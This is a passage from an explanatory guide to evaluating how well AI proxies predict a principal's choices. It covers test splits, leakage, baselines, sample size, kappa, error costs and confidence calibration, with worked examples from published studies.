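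| By time | Everything after a certain date | It can predict her next choices from her earlier ones |
| By domain | All choices of one kind, such as hotels | What it learned about her elsewhere carries over |
| By person | Everything from certain people | The method works for people its developers never trained it on |

A test split by case is the easiest to pass, and near-duplicates can make it meaningless. If the traveller books the same Monday flight every month, a random split will put some of those bookings in the proxy's records and others in the test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by dividing its scenarios into four groups, predicting each group from the other three, and keeping every repetition of a scenario in the same group. In separate tests, it holds out one whole questionnaire at a time, and the stricter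 version also removes any training question with the same payoffs as a test question.

A proxy could seem far more perceptive than it is if its records contain a near-copy of the test case. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data, in which people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. It isolated the stable part of a person's answer that was specific to one question, after removing the average answer and the person's general tendency to answer high or low. An earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part, while a language model that had much of the person's other survey data, but not that answer, recovered about 10%.

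The same data suggest that a proxy's skill in one domain is a poor guide to its skill in another. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the question-specific part that the model recovered made up 13.4% of the variation around the average answer. On the other 29 questions it made up 0.4%, although people's individual views were nearly as stable there. If the traveller wants to let her flight-booking proxy choose hotels, the evaluator should hold out hotel choices for the test.

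A split by person is mainly useful to developers, who want to know whether a method will work for new customers. The proxy should still receive some of each new person's history, because otherwise the test measures only how well it guesses about strangers.

For a proxy that serves one principal, splitting the data by time is usually best because it resembles real use. Random splits tend to inflate scores. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which tested methods for predicting how far posts and citations spread, found that on a dataset of physics citations every method scored better under a random split than under a chronological one.

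### How the answers leak

Leakage means that information about the held-out choices reaches the proxy before it predicts them. A split by time should prevent this, but it can fail in several ways.

Leakage can come from other people's data. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes a per-user split, which holds back the latest part of each user's history, from a global split, which applies the same cut-off date to everyone. Suppose a new nonstop route opened in June and quickly became popular. Under a per-user split, the developer may have trained the proxy on other travellers' July bookings, so it would already know the route was popular when it "predicted" the traveller's June booking. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for checking such splits, examined a shopping dataset with each user's last item held back and found leakage in 89% of the test items.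 To avoid this leakage, *Time to Split* (2025) recommends one global cut-off for training. It adds that a deployed system can still use a person's own history after that date, so a fair test lets the proxy see all the traveller's bookings before the one it has to predict.

Later information can also leak into the test through the proxy's memory. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, replayed past queries through a search system that learned from earlier searches. They froze the documents, as evaluators normally do, then compared a memory of earlier searches with one that also included later searches. With the later searches included, the system found 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points more of the relevant items. With only the earlier searches, this kind of memory made results worse than having no memory at all, and the leak hid between a third and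 a half of that damage.

An evaluator testing a proxy would make the equivalent mistake by replaying an October booking with a memory that includes a November email complaining about the layover. Zhou and colleagues recommend filtering each memory entry by when the system observed the event. A summary is harder to filter. If the proxy rewrote its profile of the traveller in December, the evaluator can't remove what the proxy learned in November and has to rebuild the profile from records that predate the booking.

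Sometimes the source material leaks the answers. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) built a benchmark from 14 public-domain autobiographies, ranging from Saint Augustine's to that of the nineteenth-century Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi. Gulaya split each book in half by chapter. Language models condensed the first half into a profile of about 5,000 words on how the author reasoned. A model then read passages from the second half and wrote 39 questions per author, 546 in all, about how that person would act or react. The same model predicted the answers without seeing those passages, and a panel of five models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the original passage.

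For the nine authors the predicting model knew least about, providing the profile and a list of facts from the first half raised the average score by 0.89 points over providing no information. In a control experiment, the right author's profile alone raised scores by 0.35 points and a randomly chosen other author's profile raised them by 0.15, so part of the benefit of a profile was not specific to the author.

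To check for leakage, Gulaya searched for any run of seven or more words shared between a question and the second half of the book, and found none. Gulaya also asked the model to predict without any material, which showed how much it had already learned about each author in training. Benjamin Franklin, whom Gulaya added as a famous comparison, scored 3.77 out of 5 this way, so his chapters made a poor held-out test. An evaluator can run the same check on a living principal by giving the proxy her name and none of her records.

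Neither check detects the deeper problem that people usually write autobiographies late in life. The first half of the book describes the author's youth but reflects the opinions they held when writing it. Augustine, for example, condemns his boyhood theft of pears in the terms of a faith he embraced much later. A model that reads this learns how he judged things as a middle-aged bishop, which is also when he wrote the chapters it has to predict. A commenter on *AI that represents you can’t be neutral*, Gulaya's post about the benchmark, raised this objection and suggested using diaries instead. Gulaya agreed that an autobiography is a later reflection on events, and concedes in the paper that both halves come from one narrative and that the test is suited to detecting consistency within it.

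The benchmark is therefore evidence that a model can learn a narrator's outlook from half a book and apply it to the rest. It is much weaker evidence that a model could have predicted, when the person was thirty, what she would do at forty. Dated emails, messages and bookings would make a better test, because the principal produced them before she knew what came next.

### Turning free-form guesses into options

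Unlike a choice between two tickets, many instructions don't come with a fixed set of options. Suppose the traveller writes "Move my Thursday with Ana" and boards her train. She might want a different day, a later hour or another place. If the proxy and the traveller each described the intended change in a sentence, somebody would have to judge whether the two sentences meant the same thing. The evaluator can avoid most of that judging by giving her a list of interpretations to choose from.

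The proxy can supply part of the list. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model state up to five interpretations of an ambiguous request, each with its own answer. For a proxy, each interpretation should come with the action it would lead to, so that the principal can see what she is choosing. But a list made only of the proxy's guesses can't include a meaning the proxy didn't generate. According to Pew Research Center, survey researchers usually handle a similar problem by asking an open question in a pilot study, then building the list from the most common answers. The evaluator can likewise ask a few people who know the traveller what they think she meant, and add their readings.

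She may also pick something from the list that she would not have thought of herself. Pew Research Center reports that in a poll after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of people chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it was on a list, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. The traveller should therefore write down what she meant before she sees the options.

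The list the principal chooses from must also include "none of these". Suppose it has three interpretations and all of them are wrong in 20 of 100 cases. If she has to pick one and does so at random, she will choose the proxy's top guess in about seven of those 20 cases, making its match rate about seven points too high. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, cite research in which people who wanted neither option tended to pick at random or take the safest. If she takes the safest interpretation, a cautious proxy's match rate would be inflated even more.

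In their own study, 781 Dutch patients with diabetes chose between lifestyle programmes, nine times with a "none" option and nine times without. More than a fifth chose "none" every time it was available. Without that option, the study recorded these people as preferring one programme to another when they wanted neither.

Still, people also use "none" to avoid a hard decision. The patients chose it more often when it appeared in the first half of the questionnaire, before they had practised on forced choices. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest asking in two steps. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* did this by having participants first choose between two options, then say whether they would rather have their choice or neither. The traveller would first pick the interpretation that comes closest, then say whether it is what she meant. Because it may not be, the proxy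 also has to give "none of these" a probability. If the closest interpretation isn't what she meant, the proxy was wrong unless it gave "none of these" the highest probability.

### How many cases are enough

If a proxy is right in a share m of n independent cases, the standard error of its match rate is

SE = √(m(1 − m) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With few cases this simple interval is unreliable. A proxy that is right 20 times out of 20 has a standard error of zero, as though it could never be wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 cases, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from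 1927 that gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score. The Wilson intervals for a match rate of 74% are:

| Cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 60% to 84% |
| 200 | 148 | 68% to 80% |
| 1,000 | 740 | 71% to 77% |

A proxy that scores 74% on 50 cases may be no better than the lottery agent, which knew nothing about the person and was right 65% of the time. If the proxy scores 74% on 200 cases, the confidence interval around its score excludes 65%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

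To compare two proxies, the evaluator should give them the same cases, since only the cases they answer differently can separate them. If they disagree on a quarter of 1,000 cases and their match rates are three points apart, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.1 points, compared with about 3.9 if each had its own 1,000 cases. Either way, the gap could be due to chance. Ellis and Huang could detect a gap of that size because they had 3,471 choices. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, similarly notes that a two-point difference on a benchmark with a few thousand questions is often noise.

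If the proxy's answers vary from run to run, running it several times on each case also narrows the interval without taking more of the principal's time. In an example from Miller, four runs per case halve the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, and cases from the same person usually aren't. A proxy that misjudges how much one traveller hates layovers will get many of her bookings wrong for the same reason. The statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures how much this costs:

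design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of cases per person, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy's results on two cases from the same person. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand cases with 50 from each of 20 people have a design effect of 5.9, so they are equivalent to about 170 independent cases and give a margin of error of roughly 6.6 points. A thousand cases with two from each of 500 people have a design effect of 1.1, so they are equivalent to about 910 independent cases and give a margin of roughly 2.8 points.

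One person's cases can also come in clusters, such as six flights for the same conference. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage. Miller also advises reporting the number of clusters along with the number of questions. The correction works well only with many clusters, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50.

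The better design depends on who needs the answer. A developer who wants to know how well a proxy works for customers in general should collect a few cases from each of many people. The traveller, who wants to know whether the proxy understands her, needs about 200 varied cases of her own.

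## Scoring accuracy against fair baselines

Suppose the traveller's proxy matches her choice on 80 of 100 held-out bookings. If she picked the nonstop on 80 of them, a rule that always picks the nonstop would have done equally well. But if she chose each of the two tickets half the time, and her husband could predict only 65 of her choices, then 80 is impressive.

A match rate means little without a *baseline*, a simpler way of predicting the same choices. Each baseline lacks something the proxy has, so the gap between their scores measures how much that difference improves the predictions. The gap is meaningful only if the evaluator tests both on the same cases with the same scoring rule.

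| Baseline | How it answers | What the proxy shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Picks an option at random | It does better than blind guessing |
| Her habit | Repeats her most frequent past answer | It can tell when she will depart from her habit |
| The crowd | Gives other people's usual answer to the same case | It knows how she differs from them |
| The same model, told nothing | Answers with no information about her | Its records of her help |
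| The same model, told her demographics | Knows her age, sex, income and so on | Its records add more than a stereotype |
| Someone who knows her | Predicts her choice independently | It is a better stand-in than the person she might have asked |

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat and the least informative. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, chance accuracy was 50%, but a predictor with no information about the person was right 65% of the time.

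The evaluator should work out the traveller's habit from her earlier bookings, because a baseline built from the test answers would be scored on the same data used to build it. When the options change from case to case, she has no single answer to repeat, so the baseline can be a simple rule such as "take the shortest flight".

Another useful baseline is a simple statistical model fitted to the same history the proxy sees. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but the examples did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided, so the examples contained plenty of information about the person that the language models failed to use.

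### The principal's most frequent answer

A system can beat several baselines and still be less accurate than a baseline that predicts from a person's habits. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses and choose the better one or "neutral". One task was about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, and ten did both tasks. Language models then received up to eight of a person's judgements, in some conditions with a transcript of the person explaining them, and predicted that person's judgements on 60 other pairs.

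The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations, which was right 58% of the time on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. Chance was 33%, and the same model without examples scored 48% and 50%. By these comparisons, personalisation seems to work well, at least in the best of the 64 settings tested. The average gain across all 64 was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

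He and colleagues also tested a baseline that always predicts each person's most frequent label. Their system scored 1.9 points below this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The baseline is very crude because it ignores what the responses say. If someone usually picked response A, it predicts A every time.

The system did learn something about individuals. When the researchers replaced a person's examples with other annotators', accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. An evaluator can run the same check on the traveller's proxy by giving it another customer's bookings and measuring how far its match rate drops.

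The paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Annotators disagreed with the majority on a fifth to a quarter of pairs, and on those pairs the system predicted the annotator's own label 36% to 37% of the time. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority label would score zero on these pairs. But guessing randomly among the three labels would score 33%, so the system was barely better than chance on the cases where knowing the person matters most.

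### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the "told nothing" and "told demographics" baselines. It reports 19 preregistered studies, meaning the researchers published in advance which outcomes and basic performance measures they would use. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Each person's twin was the language model GPT-4.1, prompted with all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

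People and their twins then answered the same new questions, with 164 outcomes in all. The outcomes included how willing someone was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The researchers scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

and averaged the scores. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

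This formula gives partial credit, so the score isn't a match rate, and guesses made without reading the question can score high. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, random guesses would average about 0.67, and always guessing the midpoint would average 0.75.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
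| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 11.9 points. The model's general knowledge accounted for 10.5 of those points, and the demographic facts for another 1.2. The rest of the record added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

The correlations are more encouraging. For each outcome, the researchers measured whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model given no information about individual participants still scored 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question. Using the full record instead of demographics clearly improved the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197. But even a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about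 4% of the variation between people.

Peng and colleagues use a small example to explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they lack control over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. In the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

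A company deciding which customers to contact first needs to rank them correctly, but ranking the traveller as more impatient than the next customer doesn't help her if her proxy then books the layover. Correlation can still show that a proxy's answers contain useful information. If two people would answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, subtracting one point makes both twins exactly right. No such adjustment can recover the differences between people from twins that answer 3 for everybody.

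The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Full twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only the person's demographics than to the person's own answers. The average distances were 0.132 and 0.252, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The records were part of the problem. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records plus other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even with 650 people's answers to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Answers to five hundred general questions may be a poor guide to a specific choice, however good the model. A proxy with a log of the traveller's actual bookings has more relevant evidence.

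Newer models didn't solve the problem either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero did best overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six other models on the tasks from the original Twin-2K-500 study. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and on about half the tasks the correlation across people was no higher than random answers would produce. None of these is among the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do better.

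### Other people's average answer

The mega-study didn't test the crowd baseline, but Ahn and colleagues later did, using its data and three other datasets. They predicted each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers to the same question. This average beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They also reviewed 77 papers on simulating people with language models. Six applied predictions of individuals' answers and checked them against each participant's answers to several questions, but none of the six reported this baseline.

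In the mega-study data, the twins' predictions explained 4.4% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer. This fell below 0.04% when the researchers reassigned each twin to a different person, so the predictions did contain some person-specific information. But a conventional statistical model that used the same records explained 9.0%. That model was also trained on other people's answers to the same question, which the twins were not given, so the comparison mainly shows that the records contained predictive information that the twins did not capture.

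In the mega-study, training a model further on people's answers raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but their predictions captured less of what was specific to each person. Similarly, a proxy may vary its bookings as much as travellers do and still book a layover for someone who wouldn't choose one.

The crowd baseline is demanding because it relies on other people's answers to the same case. A proxy facing a new pair of tickets usually has no such answers, and it can be useful even if it is less accurate than the baseline. But if it is less accurate, an evaluator can't attribute its accuracy to knowledge of the principal.

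### Why earlier twins looked better

Two earlier studies reported that digital twins were 85% and 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The second figure comes from the same pool of people and the same kind of twin as the mega-study, though both figures seem to clash with the mega-study's results. In *Twin-2K-500*, the twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of people's own retest accuracy of 82%. Before that division, the twins were slightly less accurate than those in the mega-study, which scored 74.8%.

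The main difference is in the reporting. Dividing by retest agreement, which is usually below the true ceiling, makes any score look better. The original study compared its twins with random answers but, as Peng and colleagues point out, not with twins given only demographics. Without that comparison, readers couldn't see how little the non-demographic answers added.

The 85% result is harder to dismiss. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives more recent figures for these agents, again relative to people's own consistency. They scored 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 with demographics only. These gains of 9 and 12 points are far larger than what the mega-study found.

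A long conversation may capture more of a person than 500 survey questions do. The interviews may also have covered some of the same topics as the survey, in which case the agents were partly repeating what people had already told them. Peng and colleagues note that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. The agents scored only 0.66 on economic games, which is consistent with overlap, although games may also be harder to predict.

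Familiar questions may have helped in both earlier studies, because language models have probably read about well-known surveys and experiments in training. Many people keep a preselected option rather than opt out, which psychologists call the default effect. In the mega-study, for example, the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new version of it.

Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than the mega-study, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while the mega-study calculated it across people for each question. A high correlation across questions is easy to get. Almost everybody minds a cancelled flight more than a cold meal, so a proxy given only that fact will put many of the traveller's ratings in the right order. For the same twins, Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations across questions, but most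 of the correlations across people were below 0.30.

### People who know the principal

An imperfect proxy could still be more accurate than the people its principal would otherwise rely on. The best evidence on their accuracy comes from medicine. Across the 16 studies and 151 hypothetical scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed more recent research on dementia and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the results between 64% and 75%.

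Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from discussion, but in five of the articles in the newer review, by Clayton and colleagues, some form of planning or discussion made surrogates more accurate. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, led by Sulmasy, a surrogate's odds of being right were 1.9 times as high if the patient had spoken with them in detail about end-of-life care. Other studies in the review found no such benefit. People who talk in detail may also know each other better to begin with, so the conversation itself may not be the cause of the greater accuracy.

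An accuracy of 68% may not be a fair baseline for an AI proxy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' survey responses. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy. The researchers describe this as comparable to the accuracy of surrogate decision makers.

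But surrogates didn't predict those choices. In the medical studies, they mostly had to say whether a relative would want life-saving treatment in a dire condition, without first seeing 28 of the relative's answers to similar questions. Accuracy also depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. Surrogates' accuracy rose from 68% to 78% on the easier scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues used to test their general rule. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 or surrogates are better from a two-point difference on entirely different questions.

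A follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time when given one of the patient's earlier choices and 80.0% when given five. The study's summary reports no score for GPT-4 with no earlier choices. One choice can't reveal much about how somebody weighs a longer wait against a better kidney, so I expect most of the 75.5% to reflect preferences that patients share. Running GPT-4 on the same cases with no history would show whether that's right.

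The kidney patients were also synthetic. Their choices came from a statistical model fitted to real people, so they can't include anything real people do that the model leaves out. These choices may be easier for GPT-4 to predict than those of real patients.

For a fair comparison, the traveller's husband would predict the same held-out bookings as the proxy, without conferring with her. Having him predict from memory, as he would in real life, shows which stand-in she should use. Letting him consult her past bookings shows whether the proxy reads the evidence better than he does.

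### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to correct a match rate for chance is Cohen's *kappa*, which several of the dementia studies reported alongside their percentages. If m is the match rate and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (m − e) / (1 − e)

To find e, the evaluator takes each option and multiplies the share of cases in which the principal picks it by the share in which the proxy predicts it, then adds the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if the two sets of answers were paired at random.

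Take two proxies that each match the traveller on 80 of 100 bookings. She wanted the nonstop 80 times and the layover 20 times.

| | Always books the nonstop | Looks for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the nonstop and got it | 80 | 70 |
| She wanted the layover and got it | 0 | 10 |
| She wanted the layover and got the nonstop | 20 | 10 |
| She wanted the nonstop and got the layover | 0 | 10 |
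| Match rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.38 |

Kappa is higher for the second proxy because that proxy can partly tell her two kinds of trip apart. She wants the layover on half the trips where the proxy books one, compared with a fifth of all trips. The second proxy does know something about the traveller, but she ends up with 20 wrong tickets with either proxy.

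To find out whether the knowledge helps her, the evaluator can replace e with the best baseline's score. For the second proxy, the best baseline is her habit, which scores 80%, and the result is zero. For the mega-study, the baseline is a model given no information about the person, and the result is (0.748 − 0.734) / (1 − 0.734), which means the full record removed about 5% of that model's error.

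Kappa can also look very low when a principal almost always makes the same choice. Suppose the traveller and her proxy each pick the nonstop 95 times out of 100, and they agree on 92 bookings. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Because the traveller made only five other choices, one more or one fewer lucky guess by the proxy changes kappa a lot. An evaluator should therefore always report kappa with the match rate and the baselines.

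### When some errors cost more

Each proxy in the table makes 20 mistakes, but the mistakes differ. Suppose the traveller would pay $200 to avoid a layover on trips where she wants the nonstop. If the proxy books the layover, she saves $70 on the fare but is $130 worse off overall. An unwanted nonstop costs her at most the $70 difference in fares, or less if she values the hours it saves.

The proxy that always books the nonstop therefore costs her at most $1,400 over the hundred bookings. The proxy that looks for exceptions costs her at least $600 more than the first one does, because it replaces ten cheap mistakes with ten expensive ones. She would be better off with the first proxy, even though the second has the higher kappa.

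When surrogates misjudge a patient's medical wishes, some ask for treatment the patient would refuse, and others refuse treatment the patient would want. In a 2010 study led by Schmid, included in Clayton and colleagues' review, less advance planning was associated with overtreatment errors among White surrogates and undertreatment errors among Black surrogates. Two groups could therefore have the same accuracy but tend to make opposite errors.

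The review's accuracy figures also count unsure answers as failures, just like wrong ones. In a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs led by Moorman, surrogates were wrong in 12% to 22% of cases and unsure in another 11% to 16%. The difference matters because an unsure surrogate can look for a document or ask a sibling, while a mistaken one goes ahead.

The evaluator should report each type of error separately and have the principal assign a number to how bad each type is before she sees the results, so that she isn't tempted to excuse the errors her proxy made. If she can't give a number, she can say how many unwanted nonstops she would accept to avoid one unwanted layover.

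### Differences between principals

An average of 75% could mean that a proxy is right 75% of the time for every customer, or 95% of the time for half of them and 55% for the rest. Human surrogates also vary widely in accuracy. In a 2008 study of married couples led by Zettel-Watson, wives predicted their husbands' wishes with 74% accuracy on average, and husbands predicted their wives' with 69%. The standard deviations were 15 and 17 points, much larger than the gap between the sexes.

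Predictions tend to be least accurate for people with unusual views. In PersonaJudge, the more often an annotator disagreed with the others, the less accurate the system was for that person, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views and for those with more education and higher incomes.

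In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models did best on people who scored near the middle of a trait such as extraversion. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or they did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. The study used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but its method of scoring the low, middle and high groups separately would suit any proxy, since an average can look good simply because most people are near the middle.

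In PersonaJudge, average accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 39% for one annotator to 66% for another, but some of that spread is luck. Each annotator had 60 test pairs, which gives a person's score a standard error of up to about 6.5 points, so scores would vary fairly widely even if the system suited everybody equally well. However, annotators who chose "neutral" more often were also harder to predict on helpfulness, with a correlation of −0.89.

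To estimate the real spread, the evaluator can subtract the variance that chance would produce:

real variance ≈ observed variance of the match rates − average of m(1 − m) / n

Suppose 20 people answer 50 cases each, and their match rates average 75% with a standard deviation of 9 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points (the square root of 75 × 25 / 50, or 37.5), so the standard deviation of people's true match rates is about 6.6 points (the square root of 81 − 37.5). If the true rates are roughly bell-shaped, about one person in six has a true match rate below 68%.

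A proxy that is five points more accurate on average than guessing from each customer's habits may still be less accurate than that guess for a third of customers. A developer should therefore publish the average match rate, the match rate for the worst-served tenth of customers, and the share of customers for whom the proxy beats the habit-based guess.

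## Measuring whether the proxy's confidence is deserved

With a match rate of 75%, the traveller can expect about one ticket in four to be wrong, but she can't tell which. To check whether the proxy's confidence helps identify the wrong ones, the evaluator uses the same held-out cases and also needs the probability the proxy gave its interpretation in each case before anyone revealed her choice.

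### Getting a probability from the proxy

The simplest method is for the evaluator to ask the proxy for its interpretation and the chance, from 0 to 100, that it matches the principal's choice. This works with any model, but models mostly use a few numbers on the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 benchmark questions and found that each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. For every model tested, a 0-to-20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the 0-to-100 scale.

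A proxy's stated confidence may also depend little on the task. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that models recommended were in a given catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. A proxy that states 75% confidence in every kind of decision will be overconfident about the hard ones and underconfident about the easy ones.

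Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models questions with answers already filled in, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in their own turn. Calibration improved when the answer was presented as the user's, so an evaluator can ask for the proxy's confidence in a separate conversation, as though someone else had suggested the interpretation.

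Another way is to read the model's *token probabilities*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If A is the nonstop and B the layover, the evaluator can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) used this method in a survey assistant that filled in a participant's answer when the probability was above 75% and otherwise left the question to the participant.

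Token probabilities are finer-grained than the confidence numbers a model states, but they aren't available for many commercial models. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant also tends to make these probabilities less well calibrated. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, this training raised accuracy on a knowledge exam by about 4 points on average but increased calibration error by about 13.

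The probabilities a model assigns to its answers also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The same answers had an average probability of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, so the prompt did more than scale the probabilities up or down. An evaluator therefore has to measure the probabilities under the exact prompt the proxy will use.

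*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods. It has the model begin to write a confidence such as 0.9, reads the probability of each possible first digit after the decimal point, and averages the values those digits stand for, weighted by probability. If the model puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 7, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Averaging avoids some of the rounding that occurs when the model writes a single number.

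The third method is repeated sampling. The evaluator runs the proxy ten times on the same case, and if it picks the nonstop flight in eight runs, its confidence in that choice is 80%. This method doesn't need token probabilities, but it takes ten runs per case and measures the proxy's consistency rather than its accuracy. A proxy that wrongly assumes this traveller hates layovers may pick the nonstop all ten times.

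Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 such runs, with 50 per question. For about three-quarters of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Part of the agreement came from a tendency to favour certain positions in the list of options, so an evaluator should shuffle the options between runs. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, for models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did with the same number of samples.

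None of the three methods is clearly best. Ding compared stated confidence, agreement and a token-probability method on 50 questions, and the differences were well within the margin of error. Most of this research also uses factual questions. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) instead had models predict people's preferences from descriptions of them, and the predictions that models such as GPT-4 rated highly certain were right about 80% of the time. An evaluator with enough resources should try two or three of these methods on the principal's own cases and keep the one that scores best.

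### Scoring the probabilities

Suppose the traveller's proxy has made a hundred predictions and used only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 60% |

A *reliability diagram* plots these groups with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct readings on the vertical axis. A calibrated proxy's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 0.6 group is on the diagonal and the 0.9 group is 15 percentage points below it, so the proxy is overconfident when it is most sure.

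*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in group) × |share right − average confidence|

For this proxy it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. When a proxy uses many different probabilities, the evaluator must first sort them into bins, usually ten of equal width.

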